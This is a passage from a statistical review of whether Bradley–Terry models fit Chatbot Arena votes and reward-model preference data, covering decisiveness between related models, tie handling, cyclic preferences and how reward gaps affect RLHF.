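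The replication in the 2025 release is weaker. With a lower minimum of 30 decisive votes, the release has 981 pairs, and the statistic is 13.3 on 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.004), or 11.8 after its smaller overdispersion correction (p = 0.008). The multipliers jointly differ from 1, but two of the three intervals in the table reach or include 1. The 2025 estimates are consistent with those from 2024 but too imprecise to show that the effect stayed the same size.

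### Direct against indirect odds

Bakshi and colleagues also ran a check that needs no fitted scores. Suppose Llama 3 70B beats some third model 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.405), and the smaller Llama 3 8B beats it 50% of the time (log-odds of 0). Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of 70B beating 8B must be the difference, 0.405, which is a 60% win rate. Each shared opponent gives one such estimate, and the indirect log-odds is the average of these estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones. The direct log-odds comes from votes between the two Llama models themselves, so the two estimates use separate votes.

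The real figures are close to this example. Results against shared opponents imply that 70B would beat 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. The direct log-odds are 0.606 and the indirect log-odds are 0.418, a ratio of 1.45. The direct win rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, or 0.7 with the overdispersion correction, so the 4.4-point gap is far too large to be sampling error in the direct votes. However, Bakshi and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and its ratio is larger than the multiplier of 1.26 for size pairs in general.

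They fitted a line through the origin to the direct log-odds against the indirect ones, using all pairs with at least three shared opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope should be 1. Unrelated pairs had a slope of 0.99, so the product rule holds well for them on average. The slopes were 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other pairs from one lab.

Related models tend to have similar scores, and among unrelated pairs the slope is also slightly higher when the scores are close (1.08 in the closest fifth). Bakshi and colleagues therefore reweighted the unrelated pairs to match the score gaps of each group of related pairs. The slopes for related pairs were still higher, by 0.28, 0.24 and 0.11, and all three intervals excluded zero. Random error in the indirect log-odds can't explain this, because it would flatten the slopes.

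### Rival explanations

The multipliers could have causes other than similarity between the models. Bakshi and colleagues repeated the 2024 analysis in many ways, including these:

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Same prompt mix for every pair | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
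| Code prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Doubtful lineage labels dropped | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.12 |

The treatment of ties makes the most difference. Voters call ties in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win for each model pulls all these pairs towards even, and related models the most, which hides much of the effect. Davidson's model, with a separate tie rate for related models, leaves the size and lab multipliers almost unchanged but lowers the version multiplier to 1.21. The version multiplier is 1.43 if the model counts only plain ties and leaves out votes that both answers are bad. The tie rule therefore changes the size of the effect for versions, but not whether there is an effect.

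**Prompts** could matter if related models were compared on different questions from other pairs. Giving every pair the same mix of difficulty, code, language and stage of conversation barely changes the results. Related models could also be strong and weak on the same prompts, in which case pooling over prompts would distort their odds. If so, scoring the models separately on each of 20 topics should lower the multipliers. In the 2025 release it raises them, but 20 topics may be too coarse a division to capture the effect.

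An experiment with language-model judges suggests that pooling plays some part. Bakshi and colleagues had four judges choose between answers to 200 prompts. Adding a near-copy of one answer to the choices should take votes mainly from the answer it resembles. When the data were pooled over prompts, the log-odds of an unrelated answer over the copied answer rose by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16). Within single prompts, they rose by only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09).

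Adaptive sampling does not by itself bias the multipliers. The probability of the whole voting record is the product of the probabilities that the sampler shows each pair and the probabilities of the votes. If the sampler chooses pairs using only past votes, the pair probabilities don't involve the scores or multipliers, so they don't affect the maximum likelihood fit or the likelihood ratio. This argument doesn't cover a bootstrap that fixes the number of votes for each pair.

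**Launch timing and drift** are a more serious concern. Arena samples a new model heavily after launch, often against its predecessor, while models and voters change over the months. This drift could break the product rule if two related models were compared with each other in one period and with their shared opponents in another. Fitting separate scores for each week removes this problem and barely changes the multipliers. Bakshi and colleagues also estimated a multiplier for 387 unrelated pairs whose models launched within two weeks of each other. It was 0.99, so launching close together doesn't make votes more decisive.

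Differences between voters remain a possible cause. Suppose models A1 and A2 come from one lab and model C from another. A1 scores 0.8 and the other two score 0. Half the voters like the first lab's style and add 1 to both its models' scores, and the other half subtract 1. Each voter follows Bradley–Terry exactly. In the pooled votes, A1 beats C 65.4% of the time and A2 ties with C, so the product rule implies that A1 beats A2 65.4% of the time. But each voter adjusts A1 and A2 equally, so style doesn't affect that comparison, and A1 wins 69% of the time. An analyst would find a multiplier of 1.26, the same as the estimate for size pairs, although no voter is more decisive about similar models.

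Resampling voters corrects the intervals for repeat voting, but it doesn't rule this out, because the difference in tastes remains in every resample. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that Arena data can't be used to separate this explanation from similarity within a single vote. Separating them would require many votes by the same people on chosen pairs.

Xing's explanation for misfit is limited attention. Voters notice some differences easily and miss others, so the log-odds for a pair are

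η + β × (the gap a careful reader would see),

where β measures how much attention reaches the relevant difference and η is a default preference, for instance for the first answer. With η = 0, β works just like a decisiveness multiplier. It can do real damage to a ranking. If A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%, a balanced Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, although A is the favourite against both. (SST fails in this example too.)

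The Arena result for relatives goes against the simplest version of this idea, in which near-copies are harder to tell apart. Votes between near-copies would then be less decisive than their scores imply, but they are more decisive. Attention could still explain other misfit, but votes alone can't show whether it does. Xing proves that with suitable values of η and β, any set of true scores fits any set of win rates.

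Bakshi and colleagues found that the similarity between two answers helps predict decisiveness. In the 2025 release, similarity of wording predicted decisiveness better than the family labels, which added almost nothing once wording was in the model. In a 2024 release that includes the answers, the labels still added information. In both releases, similarity of wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning.

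### What changes on the leaderboard

Correcting for lineage hardly affects the order. Bakshi and colleagues compared the plain scores with scores from a model that gives related pairs their own decisiveness and tie rates, and found a rank correlation of 0.9999. Scores move by 2.2 points on average on the site's Elo-style scale and by 8 at most, and 8 points change a win rate near 50% by only about one percentage point. No two related models swap places. The correction has little effect because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the scores.

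On held-out 2024 votes, the true log-odds between related models were about 9% larger than plain scores predicted. Adding the decisiveness multipliers reduced this gap to 4%.

Gains in log loss are much smaller. The plain model's loss, counting wins, losses and ties, is about 1.05 per vote. The correction lowers it by 0.001 over all votes and by 0.0066 on votes between relatives. Nearly all of the overall gain comes from predicting ties better. The decisiveness multipliers alone lower the loss for predicting the winner between relatives by about 0.0003, and on votes from later periods the gain is too small to detect.

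Bakshi and colleagues tested whether the correction carries over to new models by estimating it on the 2024 log and applying it unchanged to the 2025 models. They scored those models using only votes between unrelated models, then predicted the votes between relatives. The gain in predicting winners was 0.00014 per vote, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0017, so the test was inconclusive. The multipliers estimated from 2024 also tended to overcorrect. A single multiplier of about 1.1 for all relatives would have fitted the 2025 votes best. At typical gaps between relatives, that multiplier changes a win rate by about one percentage point, which barely affects log loss.

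A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should therefore collect votes that compare the two directly. In simulations from the fitted 2024 model, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions estimated the win rate with a root-mean-square error of about three percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents, converted through plain scores, had an error of about 2.5 percentage points no matter how many votes were collected.

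Ameli and colleagues tried a more flexible approach on 1.37 million Arena votes. Their general model divides each score gap by a spread that depends on the pair, so the same gap predicts more decisive votes when the spread is small. They estimate the spreads from the votes, without lineage labels. Across 12 variants of their models, the top ranks were stable and the lower ranks varied more. In a comparison of all 30 variants, whether a model included these spreads affected the ranking more than how it treated ties.

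They also found that a single tie parameter for all pairs left errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties, and that a richer tie model reduced these errors about a hundredfold. The version they display has 2,580 tie parameters for 3,455 pairs, so it should fit the same data closely. In Bakshi and colleagues' comparison of held-out predictions, flexible models that had to learn the special pairs from votes gained at most 0.0002 per vote overall and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs. One of these models allows cycles, so any cycles in the Arena data seem too small or too irregular to improve predictions.

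A ranking that stays the same under a different statistical model can still depend on very few votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used the same 57,477 votes as Xing and found that removing five well-chosen votes, or reversing three, changed which chatbot came first. The top two were nearly tied, so their order would be just as fragile if Bradley–Terry were exactly true. When the study also required the two chatbots' confidence intervals to separate, changing the order took about 13 times as many altered votes on average across its datasets.

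### Voters whom a single ranking fails

Haghtalab and colleagues raise an objection that no test on pair counts can address. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In every pair, the model the majority prefers wins 60% of the votes, so the fitted order is a to f. The top three are then the models the minority likes least. They also construct a second population with exactly the same pairwise win rates, in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. No fit test can distinguish the two populations, though the same leaderboard serves the second much better than the first.

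Their criterion is local stability. A top-k list is stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. In the first population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three, so the list is unstable.

They tested this on a simulated population based on Arena data, with 20 models and 20 groups of users, one for each of the largest prompt categories. Each group's rankings varied around the Bradley–Terry order for its category. When users stayed close to their group's order, the top four and top five in the overall Bradley–Terry ranking were unstable. With more variation, only the top five was unstable, and with a great deal of variation, no top list was. Rankings from their two methods were stable throughout. The simulation shows that the problem can arise with realistic differences between categories, but it doesn't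 measure how real voters differ. Their methods need to choose several comparisons for each user, so an operator can't apply them to old votes.

### Comparing transitivity across platforms

Inclusion Arena collects votes inside ordinary apps instead of on a dedicated site. In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) analysed 501,003 comparisons of 49 models and concluded that their data are more transitive than Chatbot Arena's. They fitted the simplest blade-chest model, with log-odds u_i v_j − v_i u_j, which is Bradley–Terry if every v equals 1. The fitted v values were close to 1 on Inclusion Arena and more spread out on Chatbot Arena.

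This is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues run the platform, and they report plots for this comparison with no significance test or allowance for noise. The spread of v is also a poor measure of cycles. Replacing every v with v + cu, for any constant c, leaves all the predicted odds unchanged, so data that follow Bradley–Terry exactly can have widely spread v values. A better check is whether the points (u, v) lie on a straight line that misses the origin. We learn little from comparing the spreads unless the fitting method fixes the coordinates the same way for both platforms.

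The votes also differ in other ways. One app for chatting with fictional characters supplied 98% of the comparisons, so any difference might come from the task. Some users chose the best of three answers, which the platform recorded as two wins for the chosen model. Those two results always agree, so a fit test should resample whole choices rather than single comparisons.

The way the platform pairs models also limits what a test can find. A new model first plays placement matches, in which it is repeatedly compared with the middle model of the remaining range. After that, proximity sampling mostly pairs it with models of similar rating. In simulations this recovered the scores better than random pairing, but the simulated votes followed Bradley–Terry. If the real votes don't, Bradley–Terry may still fit the votes between close neighbours but give the wrong odds for models far apart in the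 ranking, since those odds are inferred through chains of comparisons. There are few direct votes between such models to reveal the error.

### A procedure for a leaderboard operator

1. Decide which published figures to check, such as the order of the models or their head-to-head win rates, and how large an error would matter.

2. Set aside a small share of traffic for pairs drawn at random, including models with very different scores. These votes supply the loops and long-range comparisons that an adaptive sampler tends to neglect. With each vote, store an anonymous voter ID, the time, the order of the answers, the kind of prompt and how long the voter took. Xing found in an experiment on judging angles that response times carry information about the size of a gap that the choices do not.

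3. Choose a period in which no model changed behind its name. Count the raw votes, drop the ties, and run the bootstrapped chi-square test with a parameter for answer order. Use the randomly drawn pairs alone if they have enough votes, because a bootstrap with fixed counts suits them. Report ε with its interval, and compare two random halves of the voters to see whether the residuals repeat.

4. Label related models from public information before looking at the votes, then estimate a decisiveness multiplier for each kind of pair. Compute intervals by resampling voters and, separately, whole model families.

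5. Repeat the estimate with Davidson's model for ties, with weekly scores, with the same prompt mix for every pair and without launch weeks. If a multiplier disappears under one of these checks, fix that problem before changing the scoring model.

6. Compare direct with indirect odds for every pair of relatives that has enough shared opponents. Where the two disagree by more than the tolerance from step 1, show the direct win rate with its interval instead of a rate calculated from scores. If there are too few direct votes, schedule more.

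7. Compare the published order with the order from the corrected model and with average win rates against a stated set of opponents. Mark models as tied if their order depends on this choice or on a handful of votes. If voters have cast enough votes each, check whether any large group prefers a model outside the top places to everything in them.

8. Before adopting a correction, freeze it and test it on models released later. If it doesn't predict their votes better than plain scores do, keep the plain scores for the ranking and use direct votes for comparisons between relatives.

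## Checking the model behind a learned reward

For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry assumption is about different answers to the same prompt. Chatbot Arena votes are used to score whole language models, so they can't show whether one score per answer is enough.

### What the fitting assumes

Each row of a typical training set holds a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that an annotator preferred and the answer y⁻ that they rejected. A neural network computes a number r(x, y) for any prompt and answer, and the developer adjusts the network to minimise

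−Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. This is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with r(x, y) as the score.

The formula uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The zero level of the reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The gaps between rewards can also vary in size from prompt to prompt, so a prompt on which annotators disagree gets smaller gaps. The Bradley–Terry assumption rules out only violations of the product rule among three or more answers to one prompt.

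*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) applies the Gumbel derivation of Bradley–Terry to annotators. Each disturbance is one annotator's bias towards or against an answer, and the annotator always picks the answer whose true value plus bias is larger, so all the randomness comes from which annotator is asked. The derivation requires the biases to be independent, which is doubtful because an annotator who likes short answers will favour every short answer.

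### Why two answers per prompt are not enough

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and one annotator judged each pair. The comparison graph has 20,000 answers and 10,000 edges, and it falls into 10,000 separate parts. The degrees of freedom for a graph in several parts are

compared pairs − answers + parts = 10,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 0.

When each answer appears in only one comparison, the comparisons form no loops, so they can't violate the product rule. Judging each of these pairs a hundred times wouldn't help, because every win rate strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap. Sun and colleagues describe this as the typical case, with N answers and only N/2 comparisons.

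A reward model can still learn from such data because one function covers all prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network recovers the true differences in reward as the number of comparisons grows, provided that Bradley–Terry holds and the reward is a smooth function of a known numerical representation of the prompt and answer. The shared function is a second assumption alongside Bradley–Terry, so poor predictions on new prompts could mean that either one is wrong.

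The check can fail even when Bradley–Terry is true. Suppose people judge answers by correctness and tone, but the reward function measures only correctness. Each step of correctness adds 1.5 to the true reward gap, while tone adds or subtracts 1.5 equally often. An answer one step more correct wins 95.3% or 50% of the time, depending on tone, for an average of 72.6%. An answer two steps more correct wins 90.3% of the time on average. A reward proportional to correctness that fits the 72.6% predicts 87.6% for two steps, which is too low even though the product rule holds for the answers themselves.

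A flexible reward function r(x, y) can also hide a cycle in people's preferences. Suppose that on every prompt people prefer terse answers to detailed ones, detailed to playful, and playful to terse, each 70% of the time. If each prompt shows only two of the three styles, r can fit every observed win rate by ranking the styles differently on different prompts. It would fail only on new prompts, where its ranking can't be fitted in advance to the two styles people will compare.

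In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show how much accuracy can vary for other reasons. They trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Accuracy on a common test set ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%. The test labels came from another reward model that scores each answer, so they contained no cycles. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the differences to the size of the learned reward gaps and how well the training pairs cover the comparisons in the test set.

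They also propose a diagnostic. If the data collector draws the preferred and rejected answers independently of each other given the prompt, the win probabilities follow Bradley–Terry with

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. Strong dependence, as when someone edits the rejected answer to produce the preferred one, suggests that the model may be wrong. It is only a hint, though. If a prompt has four answers and annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the rejected answer reveals exactly which answer won, yet Bradley–Terry fits any win rates. A test of independence would reject here because of how the pairs were chosen.

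### Designing data that can test it

The simplest remedy is to collect four answers per prompt and have annotators judge all six pairs. Each prompt then has 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 degrees of freedom. Three answers would give only one degree of freedom for three pairs, so four answers give more degrees of freedom per judgement.

An overall test also needs several people to judge each pair. Under the assumptions of Sun and colleagues, an annotator asked the same question ten times gives the same answer each time, so the ten votes provide no more information about the population than one. To keep the votes independent, each annotator should judge only one pair per prompt. For the same reason, one person's ranking of all four answers should not be counted as six votes.

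The analyst should randomise the order of the two answers and assign annotators to pairs at random. Without random assignment, a difference between annotators can look like a failure of the product rule. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B and B to C at odds of 3 to 1, and the other half are indifferent. If the first half judges A–B and B–C and the second half judges A–C, the observed rates are 75%, 75% and 50%, but the product rule predicts 90% for A over C.

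To test many prompts together, the analyst can add up X² over prompts, with 3 degrees of freedom for each. If the best-fitting rewards miss the true win rates by five points on every prompt, and most contests are fairly even, the large-count approximation gives these requirements for 80% power at the 5% level:

| Prompts | Votes per pair | Votes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 11 | 6,600 |
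| 1,000 | 3.3 | 20,000 |

A test spread over more prompts needs more votes in total because each prompt adds random variation. But a test on one prompt doesn't show whether the model fits the others, so a hundred prompts seems a reasonable compromise. If the analyst can specify the form of misfit in advance and represent it with one parameter shared by all prompts, about 800 votes are enough in principle, regardless of the number of prompts.

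With only a few votes per pair, the chi-square reference distribution is inaccurate. A parametric bootstrap is also unreliable, because each prompt's fitted rewards are very rough and some are infinite. Makur and Singh's method of reversing loops avoids both problems if the analyst applies it within each prompt. Reversing loops leaves the fitted rewards unchanged, so the analyst doesn't have to refit them for each shuffled dataset.

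Single votes can also be useful if the answers have meaningful labels. Suppose every prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and three different annotators each judge one pair. Some prompts will show a cycle by chance. Under Bradley–Terry, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction whatever a prompt's rewards, so the two directions should be about equally common over many prompts. If the true rates were 70% for short over medium, medium over long and short over long, 21% of prompts would show a cycle, and 70% of those cycles would run the same way. About 230 prompts, or 700 votes, would give 80% power. This works only if the analyst fixes the labels before seeing the votes and the misfit has the same direction on most prompts.

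Comparing answers to different prompts would also create loops. Sun and colleagues found that training on such comparisons improved their reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. But a fit test on these data would also test whether answers to different prompts share one scale, which isn't required of a reward model that only compares answers to the same prompt.

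### A population with two kinds of annotator

Pooling annotators who judge differently is a likely cause of misfit, but it can be very hard to detect. Suppose three answers have strengths 9, 3 and 1 for half the annotators, and the other half choose at random. Each half follows Bradley–Terry exactly.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive half | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Indifferent half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
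| All votes | 62.5% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Fitted to all votes | 61.2% | 61.2% | 71.3% |

The pooled odds of A over B and of B over C are both 5 to 3, so the product rule predicts odds of 25 to 9 for A over C, a probability of 73.5%. The true rate is 70%. The best Bradley–Terry fit spreads this error over the three pairs and is off by only 1.3 percentage points on each.

The noncentrality parameter grows by about 0.00229 with each comparison per pair, and it must reach 7.85 for 80% power. The test therefore needs about 3,400 comparisons per pair, or 10,300 in total for one prompt. With 100 comparisons per pair, it rejects the model only about 8% of the time.

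Asking some annotators the same question twice is a much cheaper way to find differences between them. Asked twice to choose between A and C, a decisive annotator gives the same answer 82% of the time and an indifferent one 50%, for an average of 66%. If every annotator instead chose the favourite 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, their two answers would match 58% of the time. About 220 annotators, giving 440 votes, are enough to detect the difference between 66% and 58% with 80% power. The analyst should space the questions out, since people may remember their first answer.

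Such a result shows that annotators differ, but Bradley–Terry can still hold. Under the assumptions of Sun and colleagues, every annotator would always answer the same comparison the same way, and the pooled votes would still follow the model. A good fit also doesn't show that people agree. If the indifferent half instead held the reverse preferences, with strengths 1, 3 and 9, every pooled rate would be 50% and equal rewards would fit perfectly.

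An analyst needs more than one comparison per person to learn what the groups want. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of annotator types requires rankings of at least three answers, because pairwise preferences alone are not enough. It therefore makes sense to collect some rankings to study annotators and keep them separate from the independent votes used in the fit test.

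### Evidence from preference datasets

Most of the recent measurements of cycles come from AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions and tested how well three language-model judges reproduced them. They also checked whether each judge's verdicts on three answers to the same question formed a cycle. They report running each judge three times per comparison at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and taking the majority verdict.

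| Judge | Cyclic triples | Change in accuracy after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | +0.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | −2.0 points |

No reward can match all three verdicts in a cycle. On the triples that Jahan and colleagues counted, a reward trained to imitate Gemini 2.5 Flash must therefore get at least 5.1% of the verdicts wrong, and one trained to imitate GPT-4o at least 1.6%. These minimum error rates are small, and they apply to judges from 2024 and 2025 that newer models have replaced.

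The cycle rates are harder to interpret as evidence about the answers, because some cycles may come from position bias. The two judges with the most cycles also lost accuracy when the answers were swapped. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varies the order when checking for cycles for this reason. The rate also depends on which triples count. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if, for example, one answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third then can't create a cycle. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of all triples, but in 50% of those where the first two results form a chain (A beats B and B beats C).

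*ELSPR* (2025) suggests that AI judges may produce cycles because the differences in quality are too small to detect or because the answers excel in different ways. If a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria, three answers can form a cycle even though the ranking on each criterion is consistent.

A cycle rate is more informative when compared with the rate that a true Bradley–Terry model would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' film preferences, simulates votes from the fitted scores on the same comparison graph, with the same number of comparisons per pair. It also simulates coin tosses on that graph and separately checks how well the fitted scores predict held-out pairs. The same simulations would work for comparisons of answers to a prompt.

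*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity (SST). Every language model violated SST on every dataset (p < 0.01), even when the prompt wording and option order were held fixed. A mixture of several orderings predicted the choices better than a single ordering. This is strong evidence that one score per option cannot explain these models' choices, but the options were fixed sets of items, not answers to a prompt.

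None of these studies tests whether human votes on several answers to one prompt fit Bradley–Terry, and large human datasets don't necessarily make that test possible. Much of LFQA-HP-1M comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the label marks which of two comments got the higher score from users' votes. These labels can't form a cycle because they all compare the same set of scores, so a low cycle rate wouldn't show whether people's direct comparisons form cycles.

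Cleaning the data can also hide cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, corrects or down-weights labels when a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model. It describes Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly intransitive. This cleaning may well produce a better reward, but a fit test has to use the raw votes.

Reward-model datasets mix pairs of answers from the same language model with pairs from different models. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that a single scale for all reward gaps may be wrong for such data, as it was for related models on the Arena. With four answers per prompt, two from each of two models, an analyst could test this by fitting a single decisiveness multiplier on the reward gaps of same-model pairs.

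### The case for general preference models

If preferences contain cycles, a developer can drop the scalar reward and model the preference between two answers directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe an approach by Munos and colleagues that treats training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt. The aim is to find a model that no opponent beats more than half the time.

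In the 60/60/40 cycle, Bradley–Terry rewards all three answers equally. The game's solution is to give each answer a third of the time, which wins exactly half its contests against any opponent, while any fixed answer would lose 60% of the time to one of the others. The game can help even without a cycle. In the earlier example of limited attention, Bradley–Terry ranks B first because B beats C 88% of the time, but the game's solution is to always give A, which beats each rival 60% of the time.

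A network that reads both answers together can represent any preferences, but comparing K answers this way takes on the order of K² evaluations. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to K by computing a short list of numbers for each answer. With two numbers per answer, the log-odds have the same form as in the simplest blade-chest model, and longer lists add more terms of that form. A long enough list can reproduce any table of log-odds.

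Zhang and colleagues tested the general model on cyclic preferences they built from ratings of instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It was 100% accurate on all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 62.9%. They describe the Bradley–Terry result as random guessing, but if each test case is a full cycle of three answers, a scalar reward can get at most two of the three comparisons right. Three of the four results are close to that limit of 66.7%. Because the cycles were built into the data, the experiment shows that the general model can represent cyclic preferences but doesn't measure how often people have them.

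With a base model of 2 billion parameters, the general model scored 82.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while Bradley–Terry scored 74.9%. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. RewardBench tests whether the model prefers one given answer over another for each prompt, and a scalar reward can satisfy every such pair. The gain therefore can't come from representing cycles in the test data. It may come from the more flexible output layer, or from how that layer affects training.

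Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a language model and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The length-controlled rate adjusts for such judges' preference for longer answers. These are the results after the third and last round of training, where SPPO is an existing training method and GPO is the one they propose:

| Preference model size, method | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, general | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, general |
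|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

In every row, the general model has the higher win rate before adjusting for length and the lower one after. In the last row, its average answer was 65% longer. So these results don't establish that it led to better answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) continues this line of work by separating the transitive part of the preferences from the cyclic part.

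### When the order of the answers is enough

Sun and colleagues object to Bradley–Terry for a different reason, arguing that reward models don't need it. If a reward is used only to pick the best answer, any increasing transformation of the true reward works equally well, even if it implies the wrong win rates. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from one answer alone whether it won its comparison, and using the predicted log-odds as the reward.

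They compared the two methods by generating 500 answers to each test prompt and returning the one with the highest learned reward. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with errors added to the labels. The classifiers generally did better, particularly with many wrong labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The experiment shows that a good ranking doesn't require the Bradley–Terry loss, but the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it doesn't show how well either method works when that model is false.

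Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. It assumes that a true reward exists and that annotators' accuracy depends only on the gap in true reward and rises with it. These assumptions imply SST, so the argument applies when the link function is wrong but not when preferences form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward agreeing with every majority exists exactly when the majority preferences are transitive.

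Even when such a reward exists, training may not find it. In the example where A is a 60% favourite against both rivals, the order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but Bradley–Terry puts B first because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. The classifier would also put B first if it estimated these average win rates accurately and opponents were chosen evenly. A developer who needs only the order should still check that the learned order matches direct votes between the top answers.

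Some uses of a reward need more than the order:

| Use | What must be right |
|---|---|
| Returning the best of N answers | The order within a prompt, especially at the top |
| Choosing a better and a worse answer for further training | The order within a prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model | The reward gaps within a prompt |
| Predicting win rates, or discarding pairs that are close to even | The odds |
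| Comparing two language models by average reward on the same prompts | The reward gaps, on a scale that is comparable across prompts |
| Accepting answers above one fixed reward on all prompts | The zero level of every prompt |

Reinforcement learning is the most important case where the gaps matter. With the usual penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

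(its probability under the starting model) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, people prefer A 75% of the time, and β is 1. The correct reward gap of log 3 leads to a model that gives A 75% of the time. A reward with the same order and twice the gap leads to 90%. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes nothing here, but in the last row of the table it changes which answers pass. Comparisons within prompts can't determine that constant, even if Bradley–Terry is exactly true.

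When the Bradley–Terry model is false, more training data doesn't correct the predicted win rates. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting reward, one that followed Bradley–Terry and one that didn't. After about 131,000 comparisons, the learned reward was close to that best fit in both cases, but the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the other.
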